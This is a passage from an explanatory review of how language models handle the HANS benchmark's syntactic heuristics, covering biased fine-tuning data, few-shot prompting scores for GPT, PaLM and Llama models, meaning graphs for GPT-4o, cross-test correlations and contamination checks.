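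The counts may explain why the effect was so weak. Full overlap is about twice as common in the synthetic pairs as in the human ones, but counterexamples make up about 9% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 10% in MNLI. The generator had learned from MNLI and reproduced its imbalance almost unchanged, so the synthetic pairs added little new evidence that overlap predicts entailment.

The biased set made accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs fall towards zero as training went on. This is the opposite of inoculation, because the added examples support the heuristic instead of contradicting it.

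Here the model got worse, and the choice of pairs must be the cause, because the random and biased sets came from the same generator and had the same size and label balance. The training data can therefore control how much a 7-billion-parameter model relies on overlap, even when its pre-training stays the same. Ordinary inoculation cannot show this, because counterexamples that improve a model may have taught it a skill it lacked.

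This result doesn't show that the much milder imbalance in MNLI causes the heuristic. The biased set had about 26 times as many entailed pairs with full overlap as the random set, and no counterexamples. It also had no entailed pairs without full overlap, which make up over 98% of the entailed pairs in MNLI. A model could therefore identify entailment in the biased set by overlap alone, which probably explains why training on it also gave the worst results on almost every other test. A better test of MNLI's own imbalance would remove only the 90 or so counterexamples from the random set.

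### Eight examples in the prompt

A model that learns the task from its prompt isn't fine-tuned on MNLI, so it avoids most of the data that could teach it the heuristic. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested ten models this way in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. Each prompt contained eight MNLI pairs with their answers, followed by a HANS pair and the question of whether its second sentence was "definitely true" given the first. They used 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. In a second condition, the eight examples also included a short analysis naming the subject, verb and other parts of each sentence, and the model had to write one before answering. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

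The table covers nine of the models. The first four columns of scores are for direct answers.

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Balanced accuracy, direct | Balanced accuracy, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 86% | 76% | 85% | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 99% | 70% | 74% | 86.5% | 78.0% |
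| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 98% | 86% | 88% | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 99% | 50% | 61% | 83.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| PaLM | 98% | 97% | 57% | 27% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 78% | 36% | 3% | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 99% | 78% | 27% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 96% | 56% | 55% | 79.0% | 73.5% |

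Seven of the nine models got at least 94% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, far above BERT's average of 28%. Only about one in 200 prompts with eight random MNLI pairs would include a counterexample, so the examples are very unlikely to have taught the models not to rely on overlap. The models must have learned this in pre-training or, in some cases, in later instruction tuning.

The other two heuristics were much harder to avoid. GPT-4 got about half of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs right, and Flan-PaLM got almost none of the constituent pairs right. RoBERTa-base also did best on the overlap group, and inversion training helped BERT mainly on that group. A model can evidently track subjects and objects well and still accept that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" entails "The actor slept". With only 100 pairs per cell, a score near 50% has a margin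 of error of about ten points, but many of these differences are far larger.

GPT-3 scores well in the non-entailed columns only because it answered "no" so often that it got 44% of the entailed pairs wrong. Similarly, text-davinci-002 got 91% of non-entailed pairs right, compared with 70% for its successor, text-davinci-003, but it wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the entailed pairs. As a result, text-davinci-003 had slightly higher balanced accuracy on HANS, although Mueller and colleagues suspect from their other tests that training on human feedback harmed its use of syntax.

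### Written analysis often made things worse

When the models first identified the subject and object of each sentence, balanced accuracy fell for eight of the nine in the table. GPT-3 began to label almost every pair as entailed, getting 99% of entailed pairs right but 2% of non-entailed ones. GPT-4 dropped only three points, too little to mean much in a test of this size.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the analysis can increase a model's reliance on the heuristics. This may be because the worked examples show which words have the same role in both sentences. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis has a match in the premise, so such an analysis would find plenty of agreement even when the answer is "no". Mueller and colleagues tried only one format on HANS, and a different one might work better.

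The tenth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 8% of entailed and 9% of non-entailed pairs right when it had to write an analysis. A model that always gave the same answer would get 100% on one of the two groups, so neither heuristic explains this result. The model probably failed to give usable answers.

### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

With eight examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B averaged 68% on non-entailed pairs, while the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. Fine-tuning on MNLI may have strengthened the heuristic in the smaller model, but the two also differ in size, pre-training and the number of examples. Prompting can also leave a model close to chance, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* found with Gemma 3 1B.

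A cleaner comparison of fine-tuning and prompting would use the same model and examples for both. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, using artificial languages made of digits or letters so that no model could have seen the data before. The models had to give grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning worked better when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings. When some of the grammar's rules changed for the test, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the new language was close to the old one. These strings have no meaning, so the result may not apply to inference, but it gives no reason to expect prompting to generalize further than fine-tuning.

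### GPT-4o and meaning graphs

Min, Yang and Wein found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. They had tried to help BERT with Abstract Meaning Representations, without success, and they also gave these graphs to GPT-4o. With five examples in the prompt, the results were nearly the same as in this table.

| Input to GPT-4o | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 91% | 82% |
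| Sentences and graphs | 75% | 87% |
| Graphs alone | 68% | 70% |

The graphs raised accuracy on HANS by 5 points and lowered it on MNLI by 16 points. Min, Yang and Wein attribute both changes to a stronger tendency to answer "no". Two sentences with the same meaning can have quite different graphs, so the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording.

By their counts, GPT-4o gave 1,759 more "no" answers on the 30,000 HANS pairs when it had the graphs, and about 1,500 more correct answers. So roughly 1,630 of the additional "no" answers were right and 130 wrong. On MNLI it gave 2,274 more "no" answers, of which about 350 were right and 1,920 wrong by the same calculation. On HANS, then, the additional "no" answers were mostly for non-entailed pairs. GPT-4o may already have been less sure of those pairs, so that a small shift toward "no" changed mainly those answers. This would be another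 case where a shift in the decision boundary improves balanced accuracy without any better grasp of grammar. In any case, the method is not much of a remedy, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary sentences by 16 points.

In an appendix on their BERT experiments, they add that fine-tuning for more than ten epochs significantly improved HANS accuracy in all settings, which agrees with Tu and colleagues' findings. This could matter for larger models too, because Boglioni and colleagues reported each model's scores at the point in training where its MNLI accuracy was highest. If HANS accuracy peaks later, their figures understate what the models could reach.

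### Whether progress on HANS predicts progress elsewhere

Boglioni and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model that does well on one shifted test set (one that differs systematically from the training data) also does well on others. They used HANS, the paraphrase set PAWS, the adversarially written ANLI and four other test sets.

A plain correlation between two such sets would say little. Early in training a model is bad at everything, and later it is better at everything, so almost any two scores rise together. Partial correlation removes this common trend:

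1. Save the model at many points during fine-tuning, and test each saved version on MNLI and on all the shifted sets.
2. For each shifted set, fit a curve that predicts its score from the MNLI score.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The remainder, or residual, is how much better or worse the model did than its MNLI score would suggest.
4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals of two shifted sets.

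If a model with 80% on MNLI is expected to score 55% on HANS and 60% on PAWS but scores 60% and 57%, its residuals are +5 and −3. The partial correlation is negative if saved versions that score higher than expected on HANS usually score lower than expected on PAWS, and positive if they usually score higher than expected on both.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the correlations between test sets. Scores on two test sets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and they were similar whether the training pairs came from MNLI or SNLI. The final scores were also uneven. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing.

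This is a reason not to treat a higher HANS score as evidence of better inference in general. It is weaker evidence about inversion or inoculation, because the study tracked models during ordinary fine-tuning and did not test any remedy. Several of the models also stayed close to 50% on HANS throughout, so their residuals may be mostly noise, which would not correlate with anything. A separate experiment is needed to test whether a model that improves on HANS after seeing inverted sentences also improves on PAWS or ANLI.

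HANS also isolates one kind of misleading cue, whereas real sentences can contain several. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) addresses this with test sets in which every example combines three or five kinds of bias. It evaluates Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, and other models on these sets and on HANS.

### Contamination

HANS and its labels have been public since 2019, so any model pre-trained on web text since then may have seen the test pairs, a problem known as contamination. This could affect the newer models' scores but not those of BERT, which came out in 2018.

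Attempts to check whether large language models were trained on these datasets have been inconclusive. Boglioni and colleagues applied two detection methods to OPT and OLMo2 and got no clear answer in most cases, although the results suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. Mueller and colleagues asked the GPT models whether they had seen the data from their sentence-transformation tests, and the models did not report having seen it. Google's Bard, which they did not otherwise test, answered that it had seen datasets like HANS. Such answers are weak evidence either way. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models that Gao and colleagues tested on HANS, was pre-trained on MNLI because it did much better on MNLI than other models, but it could also just be a better model.

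Contamination would normally raise scores, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures. Earlier exposure to the data could partly explain GPT-4's 94% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, but not its 48% and 49% on the other two groups. Those low scores also make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the labels, since all three groups are in the same file.

On MNLI, there is better evidence that shortcuts matter more than memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from the test pairs, which should make most of them impossible to judge. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

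share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance)

The models that answered without first writing out their reasoning kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, which was designed to avoid easy cues. If memorization were the reason, models should do better on pairs whose text appears in their pre-training data. The researchers searched for the premises in a public pre-training corpus and found no such advantage for the four open models.

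They then built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight language models could have seen. The models kept 50–75% of their advantage on pairs written in the style of MNLI and 37–57% on pairs written to avoid MNLI's best-known cues. Memorisation cannot explain the pattern, since it appeared in unseen text.

These cues are mostly words in the hypothesis, such as "not", that suggest a label regardless of the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test HANS, and they mention word overlap only as one possible reason for a result they could not explain. With the nouns left in, all eight models got 93–98% of the cue-free pairs right. Those pairs were not designed to make word overlap misleading, so the high scores do not show that the models no longer use the heuristics.

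The older HANS results do not show that the heuristics persist in the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the fine-tuned models have at most 32 billion parameters. Testing current models on new pairs would be more informative. New nouns and verbs in the old templates would show whether a model had memorised particular pairs, and new constructions would show whether it had learned only the templates.
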